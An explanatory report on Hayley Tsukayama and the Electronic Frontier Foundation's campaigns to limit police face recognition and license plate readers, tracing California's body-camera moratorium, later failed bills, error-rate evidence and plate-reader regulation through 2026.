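# Hayley Tsukayama and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on limits to police face recognition and surveillance technology

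## Who Hayley Tsukayama is, and what EFF asks of state and local law

Hayley Tsukayama is Director of State Affairs at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that lobbies and litigates over privacy and free speech in technology. She works on state legislation, including limits on what police may record about people they do not suspect of anything, how long they may keep the records, and who may search them. Congress has not settled most of these questions, so they fall to state legislatures and city councils.

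Most of the argument concerns two technologies. Face recognition is software that turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces to identify or verify a person. An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that records the plate of every passing vehicle, along with the time and place. EFF would like police to stop using both, but it asks for different laws for each, partly because the systems work differently.

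### From reporting to state legislation

Hayley Tsukayama joined The Washington Post in 2010, after a master's degree at the University of Missouri, and later left for EFF, as Talking Biz News reported at the time. According to her EFF staff biography, *Hayley Tsukayama*, she spent nearly eight years at the paper as a consumer technology reporter, writing about the industry's largest companies. One version of EFF's page lists her as a legislative activist, and another lists her as associate director of legislative activism.

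Tsukayama works with EFF's legislative team to decide the organization's positions on state bills and how to explain them in public. She also works with lawmakers, community groups and other advocates across the country. Besides surveillance, she covers health privacy, consumer data privacy and the right to repair one's own devices. EFF monitored nearly 100 bills in California in a single session (EFF, 2024).

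Some of that work is supporting or opposing bills, and some is sponsoring them. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps shape a bill and campaigns for it while a legislator carries it. In its review of the following session, EFF (2025) listed one bill it had sponsored, A.B. 1337, which would have applied state agencies' privacy rules to counties and cities. It stalled in a Senate committee. EFF also supported S.B. 524, now law, which requires police to disclose when artificial intelligence wrote a report. EFF usually takes such positions in its own name, so an outsider can rarely tell how much Tsukayama contributed to any one of them.

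Few pieces on police surveillance carry her name. Two concern plate readers, and she wrote both with colleagues.

In March 2021 Maass and Tsukayama (2021), in *EFF Joins Effort to Restrict Automated License Plate Readers in California*, argued for S.B. 210, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that EFF co-sponsored. They cited a state audit which found that Los Angeles, Fresno, Sacramento County and Marin County had all broken S.B. 34, a 2015 law that requires agencies to write detailed privacy and usage policies for plate readers. The Los Angeles police had no such policy, though they had told a legislative committee that they complied in full. Maass and Tsukayama also argued that the data practices were disproportionate, because less than 1% of the plates that agencies collected were linked to an active investigation, yet agencies often kept the data for years and shared it with hundreds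 of other agencies.

The bill would have made agencies delete plate data within 24 hours unless the plate was on a hot list, a list of wanted plates that triggers an alert when a plate reader scans one. It called for annual audits of searches and deletions and a model policy from the state's Attorney General. It would also have barred public agencies from consulting anyone else's database of older plate records. Without that clause, a department could have deleted its own records on time but kept searching a vendor's.

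Five years later, Hamid, Schwartz and Tsukayama (2026) take a different tone in *EFF's Policy Position on ALPR Surveillance*, arguing that the indiscriminate collection of every driver's location should not exist. They describe wrongful stops after misread plates, officers who stalk former partners, data theft, and people scared away from protests, but argue that the system would be intolerable even without these harms. "The risk is the mass surveillance itself, not a misuse of it," they write. They still want deletion deadlines and warrants to reduce the damage while the cameras are up.

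Someone worried about the misuse of plate readers can reasonably propose audits, passwords and a use policy, the written rule that says what a tool may be used for, by whom, and how its data is kept and shared. Those safeguards won't satisfy someone who objects to the collection itself, and neither will figures on recovered cars. Vendors and police mostly argue that the readers are useful. According to Schwartz and Alajaji (2026), in *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*, they pitch the readers to city councils as essential for solving violent crime.

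Her third piece is only partly about police. Tsukayama wrote an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, about how American cities and states regulate biometric information. According to Biometric Update's *Lovelace Institute calls for stiff regulation covering biometric data in US*, she found that the biggest successes were in the past, above all a 2008 Illinois privacy statute. That statute applies to companies but not to police. Her colleagues write much of what EFF publishes on police face recognition.

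### How face recognition works

The software first detects a face in the picture, then converts it into a template, a string of numbers. EFF's *Face Recognition*, a reference page for the public, says these numbers can capture features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin. In current systems a neural network produces the numbers, and a single number may not correspond to any feature a person could name. The software compares the template with others and gives each pair a similarity score. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and a score above it counts as a match.

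Verification compares one face with one stored face, for example to confirm that a traveler is the person in the passport. Identification searches a gallery of known faces for a match to an unknown one. Police mostly want identification, which is much harder.

In the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) by NIST, the US standards agency, a false positive is a search that returns somebody when the right person is not in the gallery. The rate of false positives depends on the number of people in the gallery (N) and the threshold (T). A false negative is a search that misses the right person when they are in the gallery. The rate of false negatives depends on N, T and the number of candidates that someone examines (R).

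Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* cites verification results at a threshold that limits false matches to 0.03%, or three in every 10,000 comparisons between different people. That rate may be acceptable at a passport gate, but at the same threshold, one search of a gallery of a million strangers would produce about 300 false matches on average. An identification system therefore needs a far stricter threshold, which causes it to miss more of the people it should find.

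Many police systems avoid the choice by returning a ranked list of the closest faces and letting a person pick. The FBI has said its system puts the right person among the top 50 candidates 85% of the time. EFF points out that this figure applies only if the right person is in the gallery. If not, the list may still fill with people who look similar.

Face recognition galleries hold more than mugshots. As of EFF's 2023 update, one FBI unit could access over 400 million non-criminal photographs, including driver's license pictures. Police can search for a face from old footage, social media, or a phone photo of someone in the street, and they can compare live video with a list of wanted people. A law that covers one kind of camera, such as California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras, leaves the other methods open.

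### How a plate reader works

Plate readers are simpler. A high-speed camera photographs the vehicle and character-recognition software turns the plate into text, according to MuckRock, a public-records news site. The system adds the time and location. Newer ones also log make, color, damage and bumper stickers, so officers can search for a car without knowing its plate, according to EFF's *Automated License Plate Readers*. The cameras are mounted on poles, overpasses, trailers and patrol cars, which can drive up and down each block to record parked cars.

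The system immediately checks each plate against hot lists. If it finds a match, it alerts the officer in the car or the agency that runs the camera. Some lists come from the FBI's national crime database, which sorts them by topic, such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reported that one of these lists targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Officers in many departments can also create their own lists.

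In data from 63 California agencies, EFF found that 0.05% of the records, or one in 2,000, were of license plates on a hot list when they were captured. The system stores the rest too, usually in a database hosted by a private company such as Flock Safety or Motorola Solutions. Agencies can give one another access to that database, and the sharing is then continuous.

Storing plate records lets police run retrospective searches to find where a vehicle has been. An officer investigating a shop robbery can enter the shop's address, get the plates of cars that passed around the time of the robbery, and look up where else those cars have appeared. Police generally do this without a warrant. This use worries EFF most because, over enough months, the records show where a driver lives, works, worships and sees a doctor.

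### The kinds of legal limit

EFF and its allies have sought seven kinds of limit, often several in one bill.

- A ban forbids a use with no end date. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020, and later replaced the ban with regulated access, as EFF records.
- A moratorium is a ban that expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. California's body-camera moratorium lapsed at the start of 2023.
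- A purpose limit says what police may or may not use a tool for. The Ohio Bureau of Criminal Investigation forbids, in its own policy, the use of face recognition to track people engaged in protected speech.
- A retention period says how long an agency may keep records before it must delete them. New Hampshire requires police to delete certain plate scans within three minutes, according to Axios' *Washington eyes limits on license plate data* (2026).
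- A sharing limit says who else may have the data. California's S.B. 34 bars police from giving plate records to federal or out-of-state agencies, as the ACLU lawyer Hidalgo (2026), in *Time to break up with license plate readers*, explains.
- A warrant requirement makes police show a judge probable cause before they search. Under ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), government agencies would need a warrant to obtain plate data from private companies.
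- Prior public approval makes police ask first. Under a Community Control of Police Surveillance (CCOPS) law, elected officials must approve each surveillance technology in public before police acquire or use it.

These limits affect different steps of the process. A three-minute retention period nearly eliminates searches of past records, but hot-list alerts continue, including those that serve ICE. Only limiting what the lists can be used for, or removing the cameras, would affect those alerts. A warrant requirement for stored data does not limit collection.

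Limits can also work together. Under the ACLU bill, police need a formal preservation request to keep a plate record for more than 48 hours. They must destroy the record if nobody applies for a court order within seven days, or if the court denies the order. The ACLU is an EFF ally, and its bill is similar to the 24-hour rule that EFF itself backed in 2021.

EFF supports city and state bans on face recognition and has called on the federal government to stop its own agencies from using it. Better software would not change EFF's position. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, calls the technology too dangerous for police whether or not it is fully accurate, and EFF's petition against government face surveillance opposes it even if the unequal error rates were fixed.

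EFF also wants to end the use of plate readers, but it pursues that goal through several measures. Hamid and colleagues ask cities not to buy the cameras, state legislatures to pass deletion rules and use restrictions, and courts to require a warrant for searches of stored data. They exempt red-light and speed cameras that ticket a specific violation and keep no data on other drivers.

In 2024 EFF helped defeat A.B. 1814, a California bill under which a face recognition match could not be the only ground for a warrant. EFF objected that police and vendors already accept that limit, so the bill would have looked like a remedy while the practice continued. A similar objection could be made to a deletion deadline for plate readers, which creates some tension in EFF's position. The most likely explanation is that EFF judges a partial limit by what it takes away. A 24-hour deadline would have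 emptied existing databases, whereas EFF read A.B. 1814 as authorizing searches that no statute had yet authorized.

### What a city, a state and Congress can each do

A city council controls its own police through ordinances and the budget, but it has no authority over the county sheriff, the highway patrol or the next town's police. A driver may pass cameras run by all of them on the way to work. Still, cities buy most of this equipment, so Hidalgo tells residents to petition local government before marching on Washington. By EFF's count, more than 450 Flock customers had canceled their contracts by October 2026. That is a real movement, but it is small compared with the 6,000 communities where Hidalgo says Flock operates, and some of the cities that left went to a competitor.

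A state legislature can bind every police agency in the state at once, and its law stays in force if a local council changes its position. But police and vendors need to win only one fight to stop a statewide law. California's lawmakers have failed five times to regulate Flock's cameras, most recently in 2026, according to LAist's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). A legislature can also weaken its own law, as Virginia's did when it banned police face recognition in 2021 and relaxed the ban a year later.

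States and cities cannot simply command a federal agency. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over state law, and states generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent. When California banned law enforcement officers from wearing masks in 2025, the Trump administration sued. But the Supreme Court held in Printz v. United States in 1997 that the federal government cannot force state and local officers to run its programs, so states and cities are free to withhold their help.

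Much of EFF's state work on federal surveillance relies on that freedom. A sharing limit like the one in S.B. 34 restricts what local police may hand over but places no requirements on ICE. A state also owns its highways, and in February 2026 EFF, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and more than 30 others urged Governor Gavin Newsom to revoke any permits that let the Border Patrol and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) place hidden plate readers along those roads.

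The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states to resist federal power, takes the idea furthest. It argues that most federal plate data comes from state and local police, so states that stop collecting it could deprive the federal program of the data it needs. That seems right about the data police supply but too hopeful about other sources. EFF's own reference page describes border checkpoints whose plate records the federal government stores for 15 years, a national database run by the DEA, and a Motorola subsidiary that buys scans from repossession companies and sells them to ICE. City and state retention rules for police would not eliminate these sources.

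Only Congress can close that gap by statute. In September 2026, lawmakers revived a bill that would require explicit congressional authorization for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). In a one-page brief, *Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2026), EFF asks Congress for federal oversight of plate reader use by both federal and local police. The brief's contacts are EFF's federal affairs staff, a separate team from Tsukayama's.

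## California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras

California's Assembly Bill 1215, by the San Francisco Democrat Phil Ting, barred police officers from running face recognition on their body cameras or on the footage. The ban took effect at the start of 2020 and expired on January 1, 2023. Its supporters tried once to extend it and once to revive it, and Ting tried twice to pass rules for using the technology instead, but none of these efforts succeeded.

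### How the ban became temporary

Ting introduced AB 1215 in February 2019 with no end date, and the Assembly passed it 45 to 17 on May 9. Two amendments in the Senate limited it to seven years and then to three, as the Tenth Amendment Center reported at the time. The Senate approved the three-year version 22 to 15 on September 11, and the Assembly accepted the changes 47 to 21 the next day, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 8.

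AB 1215 passed California's 40-seat Senate with 22 votes, one more than it needed. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022) blamed the time limit entirely on pressure from police agencies. The narrow vote makes that plausible, and Ting later said the bill had passed only as a three-year moratorium. EFF, which had campaigned for the bill in a coalition with the ACLU, saw the shorter version as a first step and hoped the legislature would follow it with a permanent ban.

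### What the law covered

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) barred police from installing, switching on or running a biometric surveillance system "in connection with" an officer camera or its recordings. The term meant any software that performs face recognition or other biometric surveillance. This included automated and semiautomated processes that capture or analyze biometric data to help identify someone. It also included those that generate information about a person from such data, such as software that rates people's mood or dangerousness without naming them. Biometric data included behavior as well as anatomy, so the ban also covered software that recognizes people by their gait.

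The moratorium had two exceptions. Police could use software to redact a recording before releasing it, and they could use a mobile fingerprint scanner to identify someone they had lawfully detained who had no identification. Neither use could leave biometric data or surveillance information behind.

Anyone could sue a department or officer for breaking the rule, but only for equitable or declaratory relief, so a judge could order the police to stop or declare that they had acted unlawfully. The section did not provide for damages, though it left other legal remedies in place. People who never learned that police had scanned them would have had little chance to seek any of these remedies.

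California's moratorium mainly targeted live face matching on an officer's camera, but a department also broke the law if it installed the software and nobody switched it on. The ban covered data the cameras collected, so searching recorded footage later was also illegal. A department could not send the footage to a neighboring agency and ask it to run the search, because the statute counted such a request as use.

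The law covered only officer cameras, so police could continue to compare images from a shop's security camera with mugshots. ACLU California Action's *SB 1038 (Bradford) Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) described the proposed extension, which kept the same prohibition, as narrowly focused on officer cameras.

A photo on an officer's phone is harder to classify. The law defined an officer camera as a body-worn camera "or similar device" that an officer wore or carried, which seems to include a phone when the officer takes the picture with it. The Tenth Amendment Center read the law as covering handheld devices. So did legislators, whose findings in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2023) credit the moratorium with ending a mobile face recognition program in the San Diego area. But it is unclear from the law's wording whether a search using a photo that a witness had texted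 to the officer would have been "in connection with" an officer camera, since the phone had only received the photo.

### EFF's argument

EFF noted that communities had wanted body cameras as a check on police misconduct. One federal program alone had given 31 California agencies more than $7.4 million to buy them. EFF argued that if enough officers wore cameras, a police force could become a roving surveillance network, with software turning thousands of hours of footage into searchable databases. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply a California agency that wanted to run a face scan whenever its officers pulled someone over.

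EFF also argued that the software makes more errors on women and people of color, and that police often search mugshot galleries, which hold a disproportionate number of people of color because of past discrimination. Even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, searches of these galleries would still check the faces of disproportionately many Black and Latino people.

EFF also argued that face recognition on body cameras would lead people to avoid the police. Nathan Sheard, an EFF organizer, told the Assembly in May 2019 that Californians would have to choose between avoiding officers and letting them store their images "as perpetual candidates for suspicion," according to EFF. The legislature took a similar view in its findings, listing crime victims, undocumented people and people with unpaid fines among those who might stop seeking help. EFF's posts on the bill offered little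 evidence for this prediction. They cited an ACLU poll in which 62% of respondents wanted body cameras used only to record how police treat people, but the poll measured support for the rule rather than how people would behave without it.

Better software could address the objection to errors but not the objection to tracking, because a more accurate system identifies more of the people who walk past. The ACLU's Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024) write in *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* that even perfectly accurate face recognition is "anti-democratic at its core." Greater accuracy would not fix the mugshot problem either, though comparing faces against a different set of photos might.

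### How often the software is wrong

In August 2019, while AB 1215 awaited its Senate vote, the ACLU of Northern California ran photos of all 120 state legislators through Amazon's Rekognition software. Rekognition compared them with 25,000 arrest photos, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU calls out Amazon biometrics in fight to ban facial recognition*. The software wrongly matched 26 legislators, including Ting.

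The ACLU had used Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80%. Defense One's *Face-Recognition Tool Misidentified State Lawmakers as Criminals* (2019) reported that Amazon accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing" the product and said it recommends a threshold of at least 99% for police, with a person making the final decision. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* answered that Amazon had said a year earlier that it guided police customers to 95%.

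Amazon was right that the test does not measure errors at a 99% confidence threshold, but a careless department would use the default threshold. The test also shows how much the size of a gallery matters. Comparing 120 legislators with 25,000 photos takes three million comparisons, so 26 false matches would be about one per 115,000 comparisons. Even at that low rate, more than a fifth of the legislators were matched to someone else.

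The best-known figures on demographic differences come from NIST's 2019 study of 189 algorithms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034 (Wilson)* (2023) summarizes the study as finding that people of color were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely identified. This figure describes the worst gaps rather than a typical product. It is also seven years old, which makes it weak evidence about software a department might buy in 2026.

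But NIST used clearer pictures than police often have, as the researcher Clare Garvie has pointed out. Body camera images are especially poor. A 2020 Purdue University dissertation, which the committee staff also cited, found error rates as high as 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. Its author thought better cameras and software might solve the problem. The staff were more pessimistic, because officers will keep moving and wide-angle lenses distort faces. Neither view establishes how a current camera would perform.

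Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have involved face recognition. As of April 2024, seven cases were public in the United States, and six of the seven people were Black, according to an ACLU lawyer's article quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1814 (Ting)* (2024). One was Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. They held her for 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later.

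The seven known cases are a minimum, because police often do not disclose that they used the software. Data on the number of searches are also incomplete. Los Angeles police ran nearly 30,000 between 2009 and 2020 but could not say how many led to arrests. Detroit averaged only about 125 a year and accounted for three of the first six known cases, which suggests that the risk per search there was not negligible. In these cases, police began by searching a photo database to identify an unknown offender. The cases are therefore better evidence against police face recognition in general than against its use in body cameras, and AB 1215 did not restrict most such searches.

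Live scanning would also produce many false alerts in a large crowd, even with a low error rate. In an example with invented numbers, officers' cameras scan 50,000 people at a festival, 20 of whom are on a watch list. The software correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. That makes about 50 false alerts and 18 correct ones, so nearly three in four alerts send an officer to the wrong person.

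Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false alerts to one in 10,000 people but catches only 16 of the 20. About five of the 21 alerts would then be wrong. This large improvement answers much of the objection to errors, but the police have still scanned 50,000 faces.

### The police case

Police groups argue that face recognition solves serious crimes. In 2024 the California Police Chiefs Association told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the technology had been used in 40,000 human trafficking cases in North America and had helped rescue 15,000 children and identify 17,000 traffickers. It also credited the software with identifying a gunman who murdered three LGBTQ victims in Detroit, the man who killed five employees of a Maryland newspaper in 2018, and a suspected New York subway bomber. The association wanted California police to have the technology for the 2026 World Cup and the 2028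 Olympics. Los Angeles police said it had helped identify suspects in gang crimes where witnesses were too afraid to come forward.

Some of these cases are hard to dismiss, because a face search might identify a shooter whom nobody can name. The trafficking totals are less useful, since they do not show how many of those cases police would have solved without face recognition. None of the examples, as the association described them, depended on a body camera.

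There is less evidence about officer cameras, and it is somewhat less favorable to the police. According to the California Legislature's findings in the 2023 bill to revive the moratorium, the San Diego-area program had produced no arrest or prosecution in seven years. In 2022, Senate committee staff found no evidence that the moratorium had significantly hampered police. But Axon, the leading maker of body cameras, had declined to put face recognition on them in 2019, so the law may have blocked little that departments could easily have bought. That also makes it hard to credit the moratorium with preventing all the surveillance that did not happen while it was in force.

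### The attempts to replace it

In 2022, Senator Steven Bradford's SB 1038 would have removed the moratorium's expiry date. ACLU California Action sponsored the bill, and the *SB 1038 Fact Sheet* from Bradford's office lists EFF alongside it. The May 26 vote was 19 to nine in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038*, but the bill failed two votes short of the 21 it needed because a dozen senators did not vote. The Senate agreed to reconsider it and then moved it to the inactive file the next day.

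After the moratorium lapsed, Assemblymember Lori Wilson proposed restoring it for ten years through AB 1034. The Assembly's privacy committee cut the period to three years so that lawmakers could reconsider it as the software improved. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups, including EFF, supported the bill, and more than 20 police organizations opposed it. In its letter, the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobby, mostly restated what the bill would do and added that it opposed prohibiting biometric surveillance systems.

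AB 1034 passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed to pass in the 80-seat chamber. It stalled on the Senate floor in September 2023, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1034*. A year later, legislators replaced its contents with a labor law exemption for the construction industry, as shown in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2024).

Other bills would have regulated face recognition instead of banning it. The ACLU and a wide coalition opposed an early one, AB 2261, which died in an Assembly committee in 2020. In 2023 Ting, who had written the moratorium, took the same approach with AB 642. It would have required each department to have a written use policy and barred police from treating a match as the sole basis for an arrest or search. It would also have let police search images from any source, including body cameras in real time, which the moratorium had prohibited.

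EFF and more than 50 other groups opposed AB 642, arguing that it would give police sweeping authority to identify and track people across the state. The bill failed, and Ting introduced a shorter one, AB 1814, in 2024. It kept the rule against relying on a match alone and required officers to examine matches carefully. Ting called it a modest step and argued that California could not go another year without any protections.

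In EFF's fullest reply, *Weak "Guardrails" on Police Face Recognition Use Make Things Worse* (Tsukayama, 2024), Tsukayama argued that the bill could leave Californians worse off than having no law. It expressly allowed searches of third-party databases, such as the one Clearview AI built from scraped social media photos, which major California departments had pledged not to use. In EFF's copy of the piece, she also explains that police could satisfy the rule against relying on a match alone by putting the matched person in a photo lineup and counting a witness's choice as the second piece of evidence.

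That objection is strong. Face recognition finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same wrong person from a lineup because of the resemblance. The lineup is therefore only partly independent of the match. Detroit had agreed to bar arrests based on a match plus the resulting lineup, but AB 1814 did not go that far. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle add that almost all the known wrongful arrests happened in places that already had the rule AB 1814 proposed.

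In an earlier post addressed to the Assembly, EFF had complained that defendants would have no usable way to sue. By June that objection was weaker, because the bill allowed damages of up to $25,000 for a false arrest. But the bill still did not require police to tell anyone that they had used the software, so a victim might never know they had grounds to sue. The Senate committee's staff raised this problem, and noted that the Constitution probably already forbids most arrests based on a match alone. AB 1814 died in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2024, the same week ACLU California Action republished Tsukayama's piece.

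### The law in 2026, and a trial in Canada

California appears to have had no statewide statute on police face recognition since the moratorium expired. EFF's review of the 2025 session mentions no new bill on the subject. City bans such as San Francisco's still apply to their own departments. Elsewhere, the limits on a department that wants to use face recognition on body-camera footage come mainly from its own policy, the general law on searches and arrests, and what vendors will sell.

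Vendors are becoming less of an obstacle to police face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras worn by up to 50 officers. The department had flagged 6,341 people for officers to treat with caution, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, while Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* put the watch list at about 7,000. The police hoped the cameras would make officers and the public safer, and said the software would not replace human investigators.

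The trial had at least one serious technical failure, an outage that stopped all matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The outage reveals little about the system's accuracy, but the trial shows that Axon was willing to test a use it had called ethically troubling six years earlier. In October 2026, Axon announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon, 2026). The company promotes it for tasks such as capturing a driver's license during a stop, but the added computing power could also make live matching easier.

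### What SB 524 suggests about limits that can pass

The face recognition bills failed, but California did limit another police use of AI. SB 524, which became law in October 2025, requires police to disclose when a report was written with AI. According to CalMatters, it also requires the officer who prepared the report to sign it and the department to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.

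SB 524 lets police keep using the tool but requires them to record that they used it. Such a rule may be easier to pass than a ban, though one law is weak evidence of that. A similar rule for face recognition would fix one of the main defects in AB 1814, because defendants would learn about the search and could challenge the match.

A disclosure rule modeled on SB 524 would help people whom police wrongly arrest, but it would do much less about tracking. A police report usually matters because someone relies on it in a case, where a defense lawyer can compare it with the first draft. Most people whom a body camera scans in a crowd will never be in a case, so the rule would leave them as exposed as before.

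## License plate readers in California's legislature and courts

Unlike police face recognition, license plate readers have been subject to a statewide law in California for a decade. But many departments ignored the law, and every attempt to strengthen it since 2022 has failed. EFF has meanwhile gone to court to seek a warrant requirement for searches of stored plate records.

### What SB 34 requires

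SB 34, passed in 2015, requires anyone who runs a plate reader system or searches its data to keep the data secure and publish a use policy, with exceptions such as toll collection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1013* (2026), the policy must cover the system's authorized purposes, who may search it, how the agency will monitor them, and how long it will keep records.

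The law lets each agency set most of its own rules. A department must state a retention period, but it can choose five years. But a separate statute requires the California Highway Patrol to delete plate data after 60 days unless the data is evidence or relates to a felony investigation.

SB 34 is stricter about sharing. A public agency may not sell plate data and may share it only with another public agency. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, enforces this as a ban on giving the data to federal or out-of-state agencies. SB 34 does not require a warrant.

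### How police complied

The State Auditor's 2020 report covered four agencies, including the Los Angeles police. Two had approved sharing license plate data with hundreds of organizations and one with more than a thousand, spread across most other states. The auditor could not verify who all the recipients were or why they needed the data.

Los Angeles had stored 320 million plate images, and 400,000 of them, or one in 800, matched a hot list when the camera took them. This low rate is good evidence that the readers mostly record people whom police have no reason to suspect, but weaker evidence that the other images are useless, because detectives search old records for cars that weren't on a list at the time.

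In 2023 EFF, the ACLU and other groups used public records requests to identify 71 California agencies that had broken the sharing rule, according to LAist's *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers*. Bonta then issued guidance, and his office has since contacted 18 agencies about possible violations. In October 2025 he sued the city of El Cajon, near San Diego, alleging that its police had repeatedly shared plate data with agencies in 26 states. The case was still open in July 2026.

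A department that cuts off outside access can still break the rule if its officers run searches for federal agents and pass on the results. In 2025 CalMatters found more than 100 such searches in one month of a Riverside County log. Officers from the Los Angeles police and the San Diego and Orange County sheriffs, among others, had typed terms such as "HSI" (Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE) or "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection) as the reason. These searches were easy to identify because the officers recorded whom they were helping. The same log held tens of thousands of searches with no clear justification.

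SB 34 also does not cover cameras that federal agencies own. In the last year of the Biden administration, California gave the Border Patrol permits to install plate readers. CITED, a technology project of California Common Cause, estimated in its letter to the committee that as many as 40 of these readers may be sending data to the federal government. In February 2026, EFF, EPIC and their allies asked Governor Newsom to revoke the permits. Revoking them would not require a new statute, but CITED still described the cameras as active that July.

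Some officers have used plate data for personal reasons. A San Diego police sergeant used it to stalk his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend. An officer in Shasta County used it to have a truck belonging to his fiancée's former boyfriend towed. Alexander Vanny, a former Riverside County deputy, received a six-year prison sentence in February 2026 after using Flock to stalk his former fiancée, according to a CalMatters story in the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

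The Washington Post has counted more than 70 such cases nationwide. That is tiny compared with the millions of searches police run, but the true number is probably much higher. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, examined 20 cases and found that police departments had discovered only a few through their own investigations. Most came to light because a victim complained.

Riverside County's records show that officers face few checks when they use license plate readers. The sheriff's policy forbids hot lists that only their creator can see, yet LAist reported that 32 lists sent alerts to a single user. In July and August 2025, deputies left the case field blank for over 90% of the plates they added.

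### The bills to strengthen it

Senator Sabrina Cervantes, a Democrat from Riverside, wrote the two most recent bills. Newsom vetoed SB 274 in October 2025. Cervantes introduced SB 1013 the next year, and lawmakers weakened it before it failed.

| | SB 274, as vetoed | SB 1013, July 2026 | SB 1013, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Delete after 60 days | Delete after 30 days | Archive after 60 days, then search only with a warrant |
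| Permitted uses | Finding suspects and their vehicles | Finding suspects or missing people | Finding suspects or missing people |
| Sharing | Limits on sharing between agencies | Off by default; police could turn it on for other California agencies | Restricted by default for national databases |
| State audits | Random | Random and annual, if lawmakers funded them | Random |

The retention limits had exceptions for hot-list matches and active investigations. The July version of SB 1013 also required officers to enter a current case number before each search.

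Both bills still allowed hot lists to come from the FBI's national crime database, including its list for ICE. Alerts for ICE might therefore have continued, although opponents could have challenged them under the bills' limits on permitted uses.

Newsom's main objection to SB 274 was that police may not realize they need a plate record until more than 60 days after a crime, especially in cold cases. He also argued that limits on sharing could slow the pursuit of a highway shooter who crosses city lines, that the bill would prevent police from using the data to find missing people, and that the budget had no money for the audits.

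The committee's staff answered each point when SB 1013 came up in July 2026. The new bill allowed searches for missing people and made the audits depend on funding. Police could still share data within California, and an officer chasing a car could tell the next department its plate number. On cold cases, the staff replied that opponents had given no figures on how many older cases such records had solved, though they kept asking what would happen if police found a body on day 31.

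The staff were right to ask for figures, but the lack of figures does not show that old records never help. The final version of SB 1013 was a reasonable compromise because it let police keep old records but required a warrant to use them. The California State Sheriffs' Association opposed that version too. A warrant is a real obstacle when detectives have a crime scene but no suspect, because they would have to justify looking at every car that passed. Still, the cold-case argument against the bill was much weaker once it no longer required deletion.

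The compromise would have protected drivers less, because police would still have had a record of where people had been and could have searched it without a warrant for the first 60 days. The warrant rule would never have applied in a city that deletes its records after 30 days, as San Jose now does.

SB 1013 had passed the Senate 28 to 9. On August 31, 2026, the last day of the session, Assembly majority leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry stopped it before a floor vote, according to the Piedmont Exedra. The newspaper called the circumstances mysterious. Nearly 40 police agencies and unions had opposed the bill, and it might have lost anyway. Without a vote, Assembly members never had to take a public position on the final version.

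EFF's and Tsukayama's positions on SB 274 and SB 1013 are unclear. The committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 1013 lists two supporters, CITED and Oakland Privacy, and does not list EFF as a supporter or an opponent. EFF could still have a position on the bill, because a group can hold one without registering it for a particular hearing.

EFF's general views give it reasons both to support and to oppose the two bills. In their position paper, Tsukayama, Hamid and Schwartz ask states for deletion rules and limits on use, and both bills had them. But even 30 days is much longer than the one-day retention period in the bill EFF co-sponsored in 2021. In *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards* (September 2026), Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid criticized San Francisco for keeping its plate readers. EFF may well have thought the final SB 1013 was too weak, but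 that is a guess.

### What the readers do for police

In May 2026 someone shot and killed a woman on a street in Tustin, a city in Orange County. She had just testified against her ex-husband in a restraining order case, so he was the obvious suspect. Sean Thuilliez, the city's police chief, told CalMatters that Tustin's 102 license plate readers helped detectives rule him out and catch her former boyfriend at the Mexican border within a weekend. Prosecutors charged the former boyfriend with first-degree murder.

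The plate readers seem to have mattered a great deal in that case, including to an innocent man. But the detectives used records that were at most a few days old, which SB 1013 would have allowed.

Berkeley police said they had used the city's 52 new Flock cameras in 121 cases, and that the cameras had helped them make 58 arrests and recover 37 stolen vehicles. The department solved 34% of robberies in 2024 and 49% in 2025, and partly credited the plate data for the increase, according to LAist's *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026).

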